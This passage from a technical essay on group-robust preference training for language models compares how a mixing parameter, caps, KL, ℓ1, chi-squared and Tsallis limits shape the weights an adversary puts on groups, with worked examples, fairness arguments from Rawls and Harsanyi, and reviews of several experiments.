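where ρ is their confidence in the estimate. Take a payoff of 6, equal chances for the three colours as the best estimate, and ρ = 1/4. The bet on red then scores 2 and the bet on yellow 0.5, while "yellow or black" scores 4 and "red or black" 2.5, which matches both choices. With losses in place of payoffs, 1−ρ plays the role of χ. Ellsberg credited the idea behind the rule to Hodges and Lehmann. His bettors, however, consider only distributions they find reasonable, and in all of these red keeps its known share of a third. J_χ allows for every possible mixture of groups.

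Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proved that five conditions on a person's preferences hold exactly when the person ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of priors. Three of the conditions are common in decision theory: the ranking is complete and transitive, it is continuous, and it never puts an option below another that is no better in any state. The other two are:

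- Certainty-independence: mixing two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportion, never changes their order.
- Uncertainty aversion: if a person is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. For example, someone who must bet on the colour of a ball from an urn of unknown composition can toss a fair coin to choose between red and black, which guarantees an even chance of winning.

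The set of effective weights is closed and convex, so a developer who minimises J_χ satisfies all five axioms. The same is true for any other closed, convex set of weights, so the axioms don't determine what χ should be.

Evidence about future users is relevant to choosing χ. Ellsberg supposed that a sample from the urn raised ρ from 1/4 to 3/4. The bet on yellow would then score 1.5 instead of 0.5, much closer to red's 2. Similarly, a developer with a year of usage records can set μ to the recorded proportions and make χ small.

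If the developer can state a range of plausible proportions, we can calculate how large χ must be. For a mixture q to lie within the bounds on the effective weights, we need

χ ≥ 1 − min over g of (q_g / μ_g).

A single χ may not match the range of group shares that a developer considers plausible. Suppose the forecast gives group A 80 percent of users, but the developer thinks anything from 60 to 90 percent is plausible. Covering 60 percent requires χ = 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25. Covering 90 percent requires χ = 1 − 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, because B's share would then be 10 percent, half its forecast. But χ = 0.5 also lets the adversary lower A's weight to 0.4, which the developer considers implausible. In the running example, this gives the worst-group model, θ = 0.5, while guarding against only the plausible range would give θ = 0.4.

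Ellsberg also considered the objection that the best estimate already includes the bad possibilities at their proper probabilities, so giving extra weight to the worst case counts them twice. He replied that when an estimate rests on very little evidence and the stakes are high, it can be sensible to choose an action whose expected payoff varies little across the reasonable estimates. This reply weakens as the evidence improves. If the developer knows the future proportions exactly, distrust of the estimate gives no reason to set χ above 0.

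### How much each group ought to count

Suppose a developer knows that exactly 2 percent of users will belong to a certain group. If μ is a forecast, the group's weight is 0.02 and χ is 0, so the group gets almost no protection. A developer who still wants to protect the group must be using μ and χ to express a view about fairness, and better usage records would not change χ.

Ramesh and colleagues want equitable performance across groups, but they also describe their objective as protection against the worst mixture of the groups' data.

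The best-known argument for favouring the worst-off comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. He argued that they would compare options by their worst outcomes, a rule called maximin, and would accept only inequalities that benefited the worst-off.

Chakraborty and colleagues apply a similar principle to language models. They use the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, under which a society maximises the lowest utility of any individual, and they attribute the rule to Amartya Sen. They reason that even with a reward model for each population, a single language model must serve them all. At each step, their algorithm finds the population with the lowest expected reward and trains the language model on that population's reward model. *MPO* (2025) relates this method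 to training on a fixed weighted sum of rewards. Minimising the weighted sum over its weights gives the max-min objective, just as maximising the weighted loss over α gives the largest group loss.

The method of Chakraborty and colleagues doesn't need group labels. It assigns each user to whichever reward model best explains that user's choices, refits each reward model on its assigned users, and repeats. In an experiment with Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 simulated users from two groups, and the method sorted all of them correctly after four rounds. GPT-4 also judged how often each trained model's answers beat the original model's. The table compares max-min training with training on a single reward model whose data had ten majority users for every minority user.

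| Preference set | Majority, max-min | Majority, single reward | Minority, max-min | Minority, single reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% | 55.1% | 60.0% | 45.1% |
| 2 | 54.5% | 54.0% | 56.0% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 56.0% | 55.6% | 45.0% |

The minority gained in all three sets, and the majority did not visibly lose. The test had only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points could be noise. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the max-min rule, because the max-min policy used two reward models and the other policy used only one. When the single reward model's data had equal numbers of users from both groups, the second group's win rates were 52.0, 54.0 and 52.6 percent. Balancing the data therefore closed between 46 and 80 percent of the gap without any maximum in the objective. In terms of J_χ, changing μ produced much of the gain that one might attribute to χ.

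The economist John Harsanyi, the most prominent critic of maximin, objected in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?* (1975) that it would force society to discriminate against the legitimate needs of anyone who is fortunate in any way, such as by being healthy or talented. Suppose, for example, that one model has a loss of 0.10 on group A and 0.50 on group B, and another has a loss of 0.49 on both. Maximin picks the second model, even though its loss is 0.39 higher on A and only 0.01 lower on B.

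Rawls replied to such cases that maximin is meant for the basic institutions of a society, not for small-scale choices. This doesn't help a developer much, because training can easily produce lopsided trades of this kind. Lowering χ helps more. With mixing weights of 0.8 and 0.2, J_χ prefers the first model whenever χ is below about 0.97, so giving the average even a small share rules out the extreme case.

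Harsanyi argued that people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance should maximise expected utility instead. If they assume an equal chance of being anyone, they would then choose the society with the highest average utility. The equivalent for group weights is to set μ to the groups' shares of the population and χ to 0. One objection is that small gains for many people can then outweigh a heavy loss for a few, as they do under average training in the running example.

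A defender of averages can answer that the loss may be on the wrong scale. If being served twice as badly is more than twice as harmful, the developer should rescale the losses before averaging them. Squaring each group's loss in the running example, for instance, gives

0.8 θ⁴ + 0.2 (1−θ)⁴,

which is lowest at θ ≈ 0.39. Group B's loss falls from 0.64 to 0.38, roughly what χ = 0.23 achieves. But this protection weakens as the group shrinks. If B made up only 2 percent of the population, squaring would leave it with a loss of 0.62, compared with 0.25 under worst-group training. The disagreement therefore remains for small minorities, where it matters most.

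Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi did not really disagree about decision theory. Rawls left probabilities out of his thought experiment because he wanted it to represent autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality. Harsanyi's equal probabilities represent an ideal of impersonality, in which everyone's utility goes into one sum. If Moehler is right, mathematics can't settle the choice between χ = 0 and χ = 1. An intermediate value is a compromise that follows from neither argument, but it has the practical advantage of making the optimum Pareto-efficient when every mixing weight is positive.

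### Choosing the mixing weights

Ramesh and colleagues allow any mixing weights and mention equal weights as an option. Three natural choices are the groups' shares of the training data, their shares of the population the model will serve, and equal weights. The same χ can protect a group very differently depending on which weights are chosen.

Suppose group B in the running example supplies 20 percent of the data but will make up 60 percent of the users. The table shows the result for χ = 0.1.

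| Mixing weights | A and B | θ | Loss of A | Loss of B | χ needed for the worst-group model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data shares | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.375 |
| Equal | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Population shares | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.167 |

When the mixing weights are population shares, A is the worse-off group, and the adversary works against B. Unless the mixing weights are reported along with χ, readers can therefore infer little about how well a group is protected.

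The choice of mixing weights can greatly change a country's effective weight in the survey data from five countries. If χ is 0.25, a country that doesn't have the largest loss keeps an effective weight of 0.75μ_g. With equal mixing weights, that is 0.15 for any such country. With data shares, it is 0.17 for Egypt and 0.09 for China. With population shares, it is 0.03 for Egypt and 0.32 for China, based on rough populations of 115 million and 1.42 billion out of 3.34 billion in the five countries.

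Data shares are hard to defend as weights in this case because they reflect only how many usable survey questions each country had. They give Japan more weight than China, which has about eleven times as many people. Data shares make sense when the training data are a fair sample of future use.

Population shares count every person equally, so they fit Harsanyi's argument. A developer who treats μ as a forecast should instead use shares of expected users. These can differ a lot from population shares if people in one country use the model more.

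With equal weights, the result depends on how the developer draws the groups. If the developer split India into two regions, India's total weight would rise from one fifth to one third. Weighting by population avoids this problem in the average, because the two regions would divide India's existing weight. The maximum still depends on the split, since one region's loss can be higher than the national average.

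Mixing weights that differ from the data shares also make training noisier, because a few examples then carry much of the weight. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average. With group weights μ_g and group sizes N_g, it is

1 / Σ_g (μ_g² / N_g).

Equal weights reduce the effective sample size of the 2,539 survey examples to about 2,300. Population shares reduce it to about 900, because India and China together would have 86 percent of the weight but only 27 percent of the examples. Collecting more data from those two countries would be a better remedy than giving them less weight.

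### Choosing the trade-off parameter

Ramesh and colleagues leave tuning χ for a particular application to future work. One approach is to train a model for each of several values of χ, measure every group's loss on held-out data, and compare the largest loss with the reference average.

Such a sweep needs more held-out data than small groups usually provide. Ramesh and colleagues set aside 10 percent of their survey data for validation, which is about 31 examples for China. An accuracy of 60 percent on 31 examples has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the effect of a small change in χ would be hard to detect. The worst group's measured accuracy also tends to be too low, because the lowest of several noisy measurements is likely to be one that noise pushed down. If the true accuracy were 60 percent in all five countries, the lowest of the five measurements would average about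 52 percent. Repeating each run with different random seeds reduces the noise from training but not the noise from a small validation set.

A developer can't choose χ from a sweep alone, however precise it is. Raising χ lowers the largest loss but raises the average, so a developer who looks only at the largest loss will tend towards χ = 1, and one who looks only at the average towards χ = 0. To choose a value in between, the developer has to decide how much extra average loss to accept for a given reduction in the largest loss. The ratio χ/(1−χ) is the most extra average loss the developer would accept for a reduction of 1 in the largest loss. It is 1 at χ = 0.5 and 4 at χ = 0.8.

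Few developers will have a firm view about this trade-off. A ceiling on the largest loss, in the style of Hodges and Lehmann, may be easier to state, and its meaning doesn't change with μ. In the table above, a ceiling of 0.36 requires χ = 0.25 with data shares. With equal weights or population shares, it requires no adversary because average training already meets it.

To find the right χ, the developer can start at 0.5 and check whether the largest held-out loss is below the ceiling. If it is, the next run uses a smaller value, and if not, a larger one. Five runs that halve the range each time narrow χ to an interval about 0.03 wide. The search can fail if the model changes abruptly with χ. In the earlier example with linear losses, B's loss jumps from 1 to 0.5 at χ = 0.375. A ceiling of 0.8 requires θ = −0.3, but the search only finds models on either side of the jump.

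The ceiling also has to be achievable. Hodges and Lehmann ensured this by setting it at a margin above the minimax value, but finding that value for a language model requires first training once with χ = 1. A simpler option for GR-DPO is a ceiling of log 2, the reference model's loss on every pair. This requires that no group end up with a higher loss than it had before preference training. The reference model meets this ceiling on both training and held-out data.

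## What other limits can be put on the adversary?

The trade-off parameter limits the adversary by reserving part of the weight for every group. A developer can instead cap each group's weight, penalize the adversary for moving away from the reference weights, or restrict how far it may move from them. The same losses can lead to very different weights depending on which limit is used.

If four groups have losses of 1.0, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 and a reference weight μ_g of 0.25 each, the reference average is 0.6. Mixing with χ = 0.25 gives the worst group an effective weight of 0.4375 and each of the others 0.1875, which raises the weighted loss to 0.70. The groups with losses of 0.6 and 0.3 get the same weight because mixing only considers which group is worst.

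### Caps and conditional value at risk

Suppose instead that no group's weight may exceed 0.5. The adversary gives the worst group as much weight as the cap allows, then does the same for the next worst, until it has used all the weight. The weights are then (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), and the weighted loss is 0.80, the average loss of the worse half of the groups. In finance, the average loss over the worst fraction of outcomes is called conditional value at risk. Oren and colleagues used this kind of cap in 2019 to train language models on text from many topics.

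When the reference weights differ, the usual cap is q_g ≤ μ_g/s, where s is the fraction to average over. For any number t and any weights that respect the cap,

Σ_g q_g L_g = t + Σ_g q_g (L_g − t) ≤ t + (1/s) Σ_g μ_g max(L_g − t, 0).

The two sides are equal when the adversary plays its best response and t is the loss of the last group it gives weight to. In the example, s = 0.5 and t = 0.6, so the right side is 0.6 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.80. The policy can therefore minimise the right side over θ and t together, without an adversary. Groups with losses below t contribute nothing to the gradient.

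A cap of 0.5 guarantees that at least two groups carry weight, which is useful if one group's loss may be high only because its labels are wrong. Mixing with a large χ can still put almost all the weight on one group. With χ = 0.9, the worst of the four groups would have a weight of 0.925.

### A price for leaving the reference weights

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which multiplicative weights uses to measure distance from the previous weights, can also measure distance from μ. The adversary then maximises

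Σ_g q_g L_g − τ Σ_g q_g log(q_g/μ_g),

where the temperature τ > 0 sets the price. At the maximum, moving a little weight between any two groups gains nothing, so L_g − τ log(q_g/μ_g) equals the same number C for every group. Solving for q_g gives μ_g exp((L_g − C)/τ). The weights must sum to 1, so

q_g = μ_g exp(L_g/τ) / Z, with Z = Σ_h μ_h exp(L_h/τ).

This is the softmax formula. The number C is also the adversary's payoff, because the payoff is the average of L_g − τ log(q_g/μ_g) under the weights q. C equals τ log Z, a log-sum-exp.

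At τ = 0.5, the weights in the example are about (0.485, 0.218, 0.178, 0.119). The weighted loss is 0.740 and the penalty is 0.071, which leaves a payoff of 0.669. At τ = 0.1, the worst group has more than 97 percent of the weight. Whether a temperature is high or low depends on the spread of the losses, because multiplying every loss by ten has the same effect on the weights as dividing τ by ten.

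Multiplicative weights on its own limits only the adversary's speed, so over many steps all the weight can still reach one group. If the adversary pays both for leaving its previous weights and for leaving μ, the update becomes

new q_g ∝ q_g^(1−ητ) · μ_g^(ητ) · exp(η L_g),

where η is the adversary's step size. The exponent 1−ητ shrinks the influence of older losses at every step. With η = 0.1 and τ = 0.5, the influence of a loss halves in about 14 steps, so the adversary stops reacting to losses from early in training.

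### A test on speech recognition

*Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ for Speech Representation Learning* (Khan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applies the KL penalty to BEST-RQ, a method that learns from audio without transcripts. BEST-RQ assigns each short frame of sound one of 1,024 codes from a randomly generated codebook, hides some frames and trains a network to predict their codes. Some random codebooks make better training targets than others, so Khan and colleagues trained one network on four of them. Each codebook is treated as a group, although all four label the same recordings.

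The network was pretrained on about 8,100 hours of speech in five languages, then fine-tuned separately on transcripts in each language. The table gives the percentage of words that each resulting system got wrong.

| Pretraining | Average of five languages | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 | 26.0 |
| One codebook | 9.3 | 20.8 |
| Four codebooks, equal weights | 8.9 | 18.9 |
| Four codebooks, adversary without penalty | 9.1 | 20.0 |
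| Four codebooks, τ = 0.5 | 8.6 | 18.5 |
| Four codebooks, τ = 1 | 8.4 | 17.7 |
| Four codebooks, τ = 1.5 | 8.6 | 18.4 |

The unrestricted adversary did slightly worse than equal weights, and the penalised one did better at all three temperatures. But the penalised adversary's weights stay very close to equal. At one training step that Khan and colleagues report, codebook losses of 3.41, 3.48, 3.42 and 3.58 gave weights of 0.234, 0.252, 0.236 and 0.278, where equal weights would be 0.25. These values fit the softmax formula at τ = 1.

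The average error fell from 8.9 to 8.4 percent, a surprisingly large drop for such small changes in weight. Some of it may be noise, because half of the improvement comes from Portuguese, which has less than four hours of test audio, and the paper gives only one result per setting. The experiment is evidence that a mild adversary can improve what a network learns. It doesn't test whether the penalty protects a badly served group, because it measures speech recognition after fine-tuning and not the loss on the worst codebook.

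### From a limit on gaps to a price on weight

In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh and colleagues start from a limit on the policy. They want a high average reward over K tasks, with no two tasks' rewards more than ε apart. With losses in place of rewards, the problem is to

minimise (1/K) Σ_g L_g subject to L_g − L_h ≤ ε for every pair of groups g and h.

As with the ceiling of Hodges and Lehmann, each constraint gets a price, ν_gh ≥ 0. The adversary chooses the prices to maximise

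(1/K) Σ_g L_g + Σ_g,h ν_gh (L_g − L_h − ε).

Each ν_gh adds weight to L_g and takes the same amount from L_h. We can therefore read it as weight that the adversary moves from group h to group g at a cost of ε per unit. The resulting weights z_g still sum to 1. The cheapest way to get from equal weights to z is to move weight straight from the groups that lose it to the groups that gain it. The total moved is then the sum of the gains, which is half the sum of all the absolute changes:

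½ ‖z − 1/K‖₁ = ½ Σ_g |z_g − 1/K|.

The game is now

min over θ, max over z, of Σ_g z_g L_g − ε · ½ ‖z − 1/K‖₁.

So far, nothing prevents a weight from becoming negative. If some gap exceeds ε, the adversary gains from every unit of weight it moves and can raise its payoff without limit, which enforces the constraint. Ramesh and colleagues then restrict z to the simplex. This makes the payoff finite and turns the hard limit on gaps into a soft penalty, so the policy may let a gap exceed ε if that improves the average enough. At ε = 0, the hard limit would require equal losses, whereas the soft version is ordinary worst-group training.

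If the adversary moves a unit of weight from group g to the worst group, the weighted loss rises by M − L_g, where M is the largest loss, and the penalty rises by ε. It therefore takes weight only from groups whose loss is more than ε below M. In the example, the other groups' losses are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 below M. At ε = 0.45, the adversary moves all the weight from the last two groups to the worst group and leaves the second group's weight unchanged, so the weights are (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0). The weighted loss is 0.90 and the penalty is 0.225, so the payoff is 0.675.

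The payoff after the adversary's best response has a simple form:

(1/K) Σ_g max(L_g, M − ε).

A group whose loss is more than ε below the worst group's loss, M, counts as if its loss were M − ε, so the policy gains nothing by improving it further. If all the losses lie within ε of each other, the objective is their plain average.

This penalty motivates the training algorithm in *Multi-Task GRPO* but doesn't appear in it. The algorithm uses a different parameter, λ, to balance a task's reward against its recent improvement, so the experiments don't test the choice of ε.

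### Budgets and the variance of the losses

A penalty subtracts more from the adversary's objective the further the weights move from μ. Alternatively, a constraint can let the adversary choose any weights whose distance from μ is at most ρ. If a divergence measures the distance, the permitted weights form a divergence ball.

The chi-squared divergence, Σ_g (q_g − μ_g)²/μ_g, gives the clearest result. Let L_μ be the reference average and σ² = Σ_g μ_g (L_g − L_μ)² the variance of the group losses. Both sets of weights sum to 1, so the adversary's extra payoff is

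Σ_g (q_g − μ_g) L_g = Σ_g (q_g − μ_g)(L_g − L_μ).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √ρ · σ. The adversary reaches the bound with q_g = μ_g (1 + √ρ (L_g − L_μ)/σ), as long as none of these weights is negative. The policy then minimises

L_μ + √ρ · σ,

the average loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation across groups. In the example, σ is about 0.255, so a budget of ρ = 0.25 adds 0.127 to the average of 0.6.

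Above ρ = 0.72, the formula would give the best group a negative weight. The adversary can't set a weight below zero, so the payoff falls below L_μ + √ρ · σ. A developer who instead added a large multiple of the standard deviation to the loss would lose the protection of this limit, because the policy could then lower this combined loss by making the best group worse.

The KL penalty is similarly linked to variance. At high temperatures, its payoff is approximately L_μ + σ²/(2τ). In the example at τ = 0.5, this approximation gives 0.665, close to the exact 0.669. Ramesh and colleagues mention the general connection between robust objectives and variability, and attribute it to Gotoh and colleagues (2018).

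Penalties and budgets behave differently as the groups' losses converge. Suppose training cuts all four losses, and so the gaps between them, to a tenth of their size. Under the KL penalty at τ = 0.5, the worst group's weight falls from 0.485 to 0.270, because the adversary now gains less from moving weight, relative to the penalty. Under the chi-squared budget, the weights don't change, because the adversary uses its whole budget whenever the losses differ, even if the differences are small or only noise.

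### An ℓ1 budget for preference data

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, give DPO an adversary that can act in three ways. It can change the groups' proportions, slightly alter the numerical representations of the prompts, and flip some of the preference labels. Each kind of change has its own budget. For the groups, the budget is

½ Σ_g |q_g − μ_g| ≤ ρ,

where μ contains the groups' shares of the training data. The adversary may therefore move at most a share ρ of the total weight, and it takes this weight from the group with the lowest loss first. In the example with ρ = 0.25, it empties the best group and gives its weight to the worst, so the weights are (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0).

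Jian and Yang built preference pairs from short social-media texts and used a clustering algorithm to sort them into six groups. The groups made up 40, 25, 15, 10, 7 and 3 percent of the training data. In one test set, the groups were equal in size, which is the kind of change the group budget is meant to guard against. With only this budget active, a small Qwen model reached 76.8 percent accuracy in its worst group, compared with 76.2 percent for ordinary DPO. A Llama model reached 83.4 percent with either method. Results varied by about one to two points between random seeds, so neither comparison shows a benefit. With all three kinds of change active, the Qwen model reached 81.7 percent, but it reached 80.4 percent with prompt changes alone.

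The choice of budget may explain the weak result. Jian and Yang considered values of ρ up to 0.2, but moving from the training shares to the equal shares used in the test takes a ρ of about 0.32, so the adversary could never choose the test population. They also selected ρ by average accuracy on validation data with the training shares, which does not reward protecting small groups. They describe GR-DPO as a special case of the group-only version, but with these shares that would require a ρ of at least 0.97, enough for the adversary to put all the weight on the smallest group.

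In their sensitivity tests on the Llama model, which varied one budget at a time, the group budget had a "relatively mild effect". Increasing the prompt budget helped at first, then made little difference. The label budget mattered more, with moderate values improving accuracy and large ones reducing it.

Their theory gives another reason to restrict the adversary. For log-linear policies, and under a condition on how varied the data are, they bound the distance between the model fitted to a sample and the model that unlimited data would give. The bound shrinks as n^(−1/4), where n is the size of the smallest group, so halving it requires sixteen times as many examples from that group. An intermediate step of the proof uses a weighted average of the groups' sampling errors, with the worst weights the adversary is allowed to choose. The final theorem replaces this average with the largest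 error. When ρ is small, the intermediate bound can be much lower than the final one, because the adversary can't put all the weight on the group with the noisiest data.

### Tsallis weights and a limit on multipliers

KL weights are never exactly zero, because an exponential is always positive. Tsallis entropy, which Soma and colleagues used to remove a logarithm from their convergence rate, has an adjustable order r. It approaches the usual entropy as r approaches 1, and it allows weights of exactly zero when r is above 1.

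The order r = 2 is the easiest to calculate, because the penalty for leaving μ is then (τ/2) Σ_g (q_g − μ_g)². The adversary's best response is

q_g = max(0, μ_g + (L_g − t)/τ),

where t makes the weights sum to 1. With τ = 1, the example has t ≈ 0.617 and weights of about (0.633, 0.233, 0.133, 0). The best group gets no weight because its loss is too far below t.

*STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) uses Tsallis weights of order 1.1 to 1.3 to train language models that label messages between patients and clinicians. The groups are nine kinds of communication, such as giving information or sharing a decision. The update measures distance from the previous weights, not from a fixed μ, so on its own it doesn't limit where the weights end up. It uses a moving average of each group's loss, divided by the mean of these averages over the current batch to make losses from different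 stages of training comparable.

The actual limit comes from the next step, which converts the weights into multipliers on the loss:

m_g = 1 + (U − 1) · e_g^0.75.

Here e_g is 0 for any group with at most an equal share of the adversary's weight, and it rises to 1 for a group with all of it. A group whose Tsallis weight is zero therefore keeps a multiplier of 1 and stays in the training data. The ceiling U was between 10 and 30. With four groups of equal size and U = 10, the most extreme multipliers are 10, 1, 1 and 1. After normalisation, the worst group has 10/13 of the weight and each of the others has 1/13. Mixing with χ = 9/13, or about 0.69, would give the same weights.

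The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning and standard group DRO on Llama models of four sizes. The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, measure how well each model identifies the kind of communication.

| Parameters | Ordinary fine-tuning | Standard group DRO | STaR-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 77.9 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| 3 billion | 78.9 | 76.7 | 80.0 |
| 8 billion | 78.6 | 76.9 | 79.8 |
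| 70 billion | 79.2 | 80.0 | 81.5 |

Fodeh and colleagues write that their method improves this score at all four model sizes, but their figures show a tiny drop for the smallest model. Standard group DRO raised the score only for the largest model and lowered it for the other three.

They also removed parts of the method one at a time, using the 3-billion-parameter model. The full method scored 1.1 points above ordinary fine-tuning, but without the multipliers it scored 0.6 points below. This supports limiting the adversary, but not the Tsallis weights in particular, because no version replaced only the Tsallis weights with ordinary multiplicative weights.

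In the same comparison, STaR-DRO's gentler adversary helped rare groups about as much as the standard one did, and it helped common groups more. For groups with fewer than 50 examples, the average validation loss fell from 0.313 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.286 with either STaR-DRO or standard group DRO. For groups with at least 100 examples, it fell from 0.358 to 0.332 with standard group DRO and to 0.309 with STaR-DRO.

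In a sweep over the order, the step size and the speed of the moving average, nearly all the adversary's weight went to one group when the product (r − 1)η was too large. When it was too small, or the adversary started too late, the weights stayed almost equal and training was close to ordinary fine-tuning. Tsallis weights therefore still require tuning the adversary's speed. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, lowered the validation loss of all nine groups and narrowed the range of losses across groups from about 0.12 to 0.08.

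### How the limits differ

The table applies each limit to the losses 1.0, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, with equal reference weights. The settings are not equally strict, so the order of the rows doesn't rank the methods.

| Limit | Weights | Weighted loss | Payoff after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference weights | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mixing, χ = 0.25 | 0.4375, 0.1875, 0.1875, 0.1875 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
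| Chi-squared budget, ρ = 0.25 | 0.446, 0.250, 0.201, 0.103 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| KL penalty, τ = 0.5 | 0.485, 0.218, 0.178, 0.119 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| ℓ1 budget, ρ = 0.25 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25, 0 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Cap of 0.5 | 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Tsallis penalty, r = 2, τ = 1 | 0.633, 0.233, 0.133, 0 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| ℓ1 penalty, ε = 0.45 | 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| No limit | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

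Only mixing guarantees every group a minimum weight that the developer knows before training. KL weights are always positive, but a group's weight can become negligible if its loss is far below the largest loss. Caps, ℓ1 limits and Tsallis penalties can give a group zero weight, and so can a large enough chi-squared budget.

A dropped group can miss out on improvements that would harm nobody. In an earlier example, group A has a loss of 0.7 for every θ and group B has a loss of (1−θ)². With equal reference weights and an ℓ1 penalty of ε = 0.45, every loss below 0.25 counts as 0.25, so the objective is the same for all models from θ = 0.5 to θ = 1. Mixing with χ below 1 and the KL penalty both lead to θ = 1, because lowering any group's loss always improves their objectives.

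The limits also differ in how they treat small groups. Suppose a group with 2 percent of the reference weight has a loss of 1.0 and everyone else has a loss of 0.5. Mixing with χ = 0.25 raises the small group's weight to 0.265, and an ℓ1 budget of 0.25 raises it to 0.27. A cap of twice the reference weight limits it to 0.04, and a KL penalty with τ = 0.5 raises it to only about 0.05. The results differ because mixing and ℓ1 budgets add to a group's reference weight, while caps of this kind and KL penalties multiply it. A developer who uses a cap or a KL penalty to protect a small group should first give that group a larger reference weight.

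KL weights have the advantage of changing smoothly as the losses change. If the second group's loss in the table rose from 0.99 to 1.01, the adversary's best response under mixing would move a quarter of the total weight from the first group to the second. Under the KL penalty at τ = 0.5, no weight would change by more than 0.01.

The drawback of this smoothness is that the KL penalty may never produce the worst-group model. In the running example, with group losses of θ² and (1−θ)² and reference weights of 0.8 and 0.2, mixing reaches the worst-group model, θ = 0.5, at χ = 0.375. The KL penalty gives θ ≈ 0.33 at τ = 0.5 and θ ≈ 0.44 at τ = 0.1, and it approaches 0.5 only as τ goes to zero. At θ = 0.5 the losses are equal, so the penalty keeps the adversary at the reference weights.

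### Which limits preserve convexity and equilibrium

Caps, mixing and the budgets described above each restrict the adversary to a convex, closed and bounded set of non-negative weights. The KL, ℓ1 and Tsallis penalties are convex in the weights, so subtracting one keeps the payoff concave in the weights. If the group losses are convex in θ, Sion's theorem therefore applies in all these cases, and an equilibrium exists when Θ is also closed and bounded.

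The weights must stay non-negative, because a convex loss with a negative weight is no longer convex. The hard limit on gaps in *Multi-Task GRPO* shows the problem. Suppose group A has the loss θ² and group B always has a loss of 1. If the gap may not exceed 0.5, θ² must lie between 0.5 and 1.5. The permitted values of θ then form two separate intervals, one on each side of zero, which is not a convex set. The limit also excludes θ = 0, the best model for A, even though raising A's loss does nothing for B. Restricting the weights to the simplex removes both problems, since the objective becomes (1 + max(θ², 0.5))/2, which is convex and permits θ = 0.

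The theorem doesn't cover STaR-DRO either, in this case because the game is not zero-sum. The adversary updates the Tsallis weights, but the policy trains on the multipliers, so the two players don't optimize the same payoff. An equilibrium may still exist, but the minimax theorems don't guarantee one.

The KL and Tsallis penalties also make the adversary's best response unique, which can stop the players from cycling. In the earlier example with losses of 0.5 + θ and 0.5 − θ, plain gradient steps circled the equilibrium. With equal reference weights and a KL penalty, the adversary's best response turns the objective into

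0.5 + τ log cosh(θ/τ),

a smooth bowl with its minimum at θ = 0. If the policy takes small gradient steps on this objective, the last model converges, with no need to average over training.

No limit on group weights supplies the equilibrium that GR-DPO lacks when preferences are perfectly separable and Θ is unbounded. The label budget in *TPO* does solve this problem. If the adversary may flip each label with probability ρ, the DPO loss on a pair with margin m = β h_θ becomes

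log(1 + e^(−m)) + ρ max(m, 0).

For ρ between 0 and 0.5, this is lowest at m = log((1−ρ)/ρ), so making the policy ever more certain no longer helps. At ρ = 0.25 the target is log 3, the same value as in the earlier example where three out of four labellers agreed.

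## What have experiments on language models found?

Ramesh and colleagues tested GR-DPO and GR-IPO on artificial preferences, where the true rewards are known. They also tested GR-IPO on a language model trained on survey answers. Two later projects tested an adversary on reasoning tasks, where a program can check each answer.

### Artificial preferences with two groups

In the artificial data, each prompt is a point (x₁, x₂) in a square with sides of length 1, and there are eight possible answers, numbered y = 0 to 7. With u = 1 + y/8, the true reward of an answer is

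Σ_j [u cos(πx_j) + 3 sin(πx_j)/u], summed over j = 1 and 2.

This formula holds for both groups, so they agree about which answers are good, but they conflict because the model's features for an answer depend on the group. Each answer has four features, and the second group's features are the first group's with neighbouring entries swapped. The parameters that reproduce the rewards are (1, 3, 1, 3) for the first group and (3, 1, 3, 1) for the second, but the model has only one set of parameters for both.

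At the prompt (0.25, 0.25), for example, answer 0 is best for both groups, with a reward of 5.66. A model with the first group's ideal parameters picks answer 0 for that group but answer 7 for the second group, which then gets a reward of only 4.91. The difference of about 0.74 is the second group's reward error at this prompt.

Ramesh and colleagues used 300 preference pairs and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They compared the robust methods with ordinary DPO and IPO and with importance sampling, which weights the groups equally. The comparison used two measures, the largest group loss on validation data and the largest average reward error of any group. They varied the groups in three ways:

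- **Size only.** The robust methods did best on both measures, but their lead over importance sampling was smaller than when difficulty also differed. Importance sampling already corrects for size.
- **Difficulty only.** With groups of equal size, importance sampling is the same as ordinary training. The robust methods did better than both.
- **Size and difficulty.** The robust methods had a clear lead over both alternatives.

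An adversary is therefore most useful when one group's preferences are harder to learn, because this can't be inferred from group sizes. If the groups differ only in size, fixed weights achieve much of the same effect without an adversary.

### Survey answers from five countries

For the language-model test, Ramesh and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,554 multiple-choice survey questions about subjects such as politics, religion and technology. It records the percentage of people in each country who chose each option. They trained Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, on the answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan.

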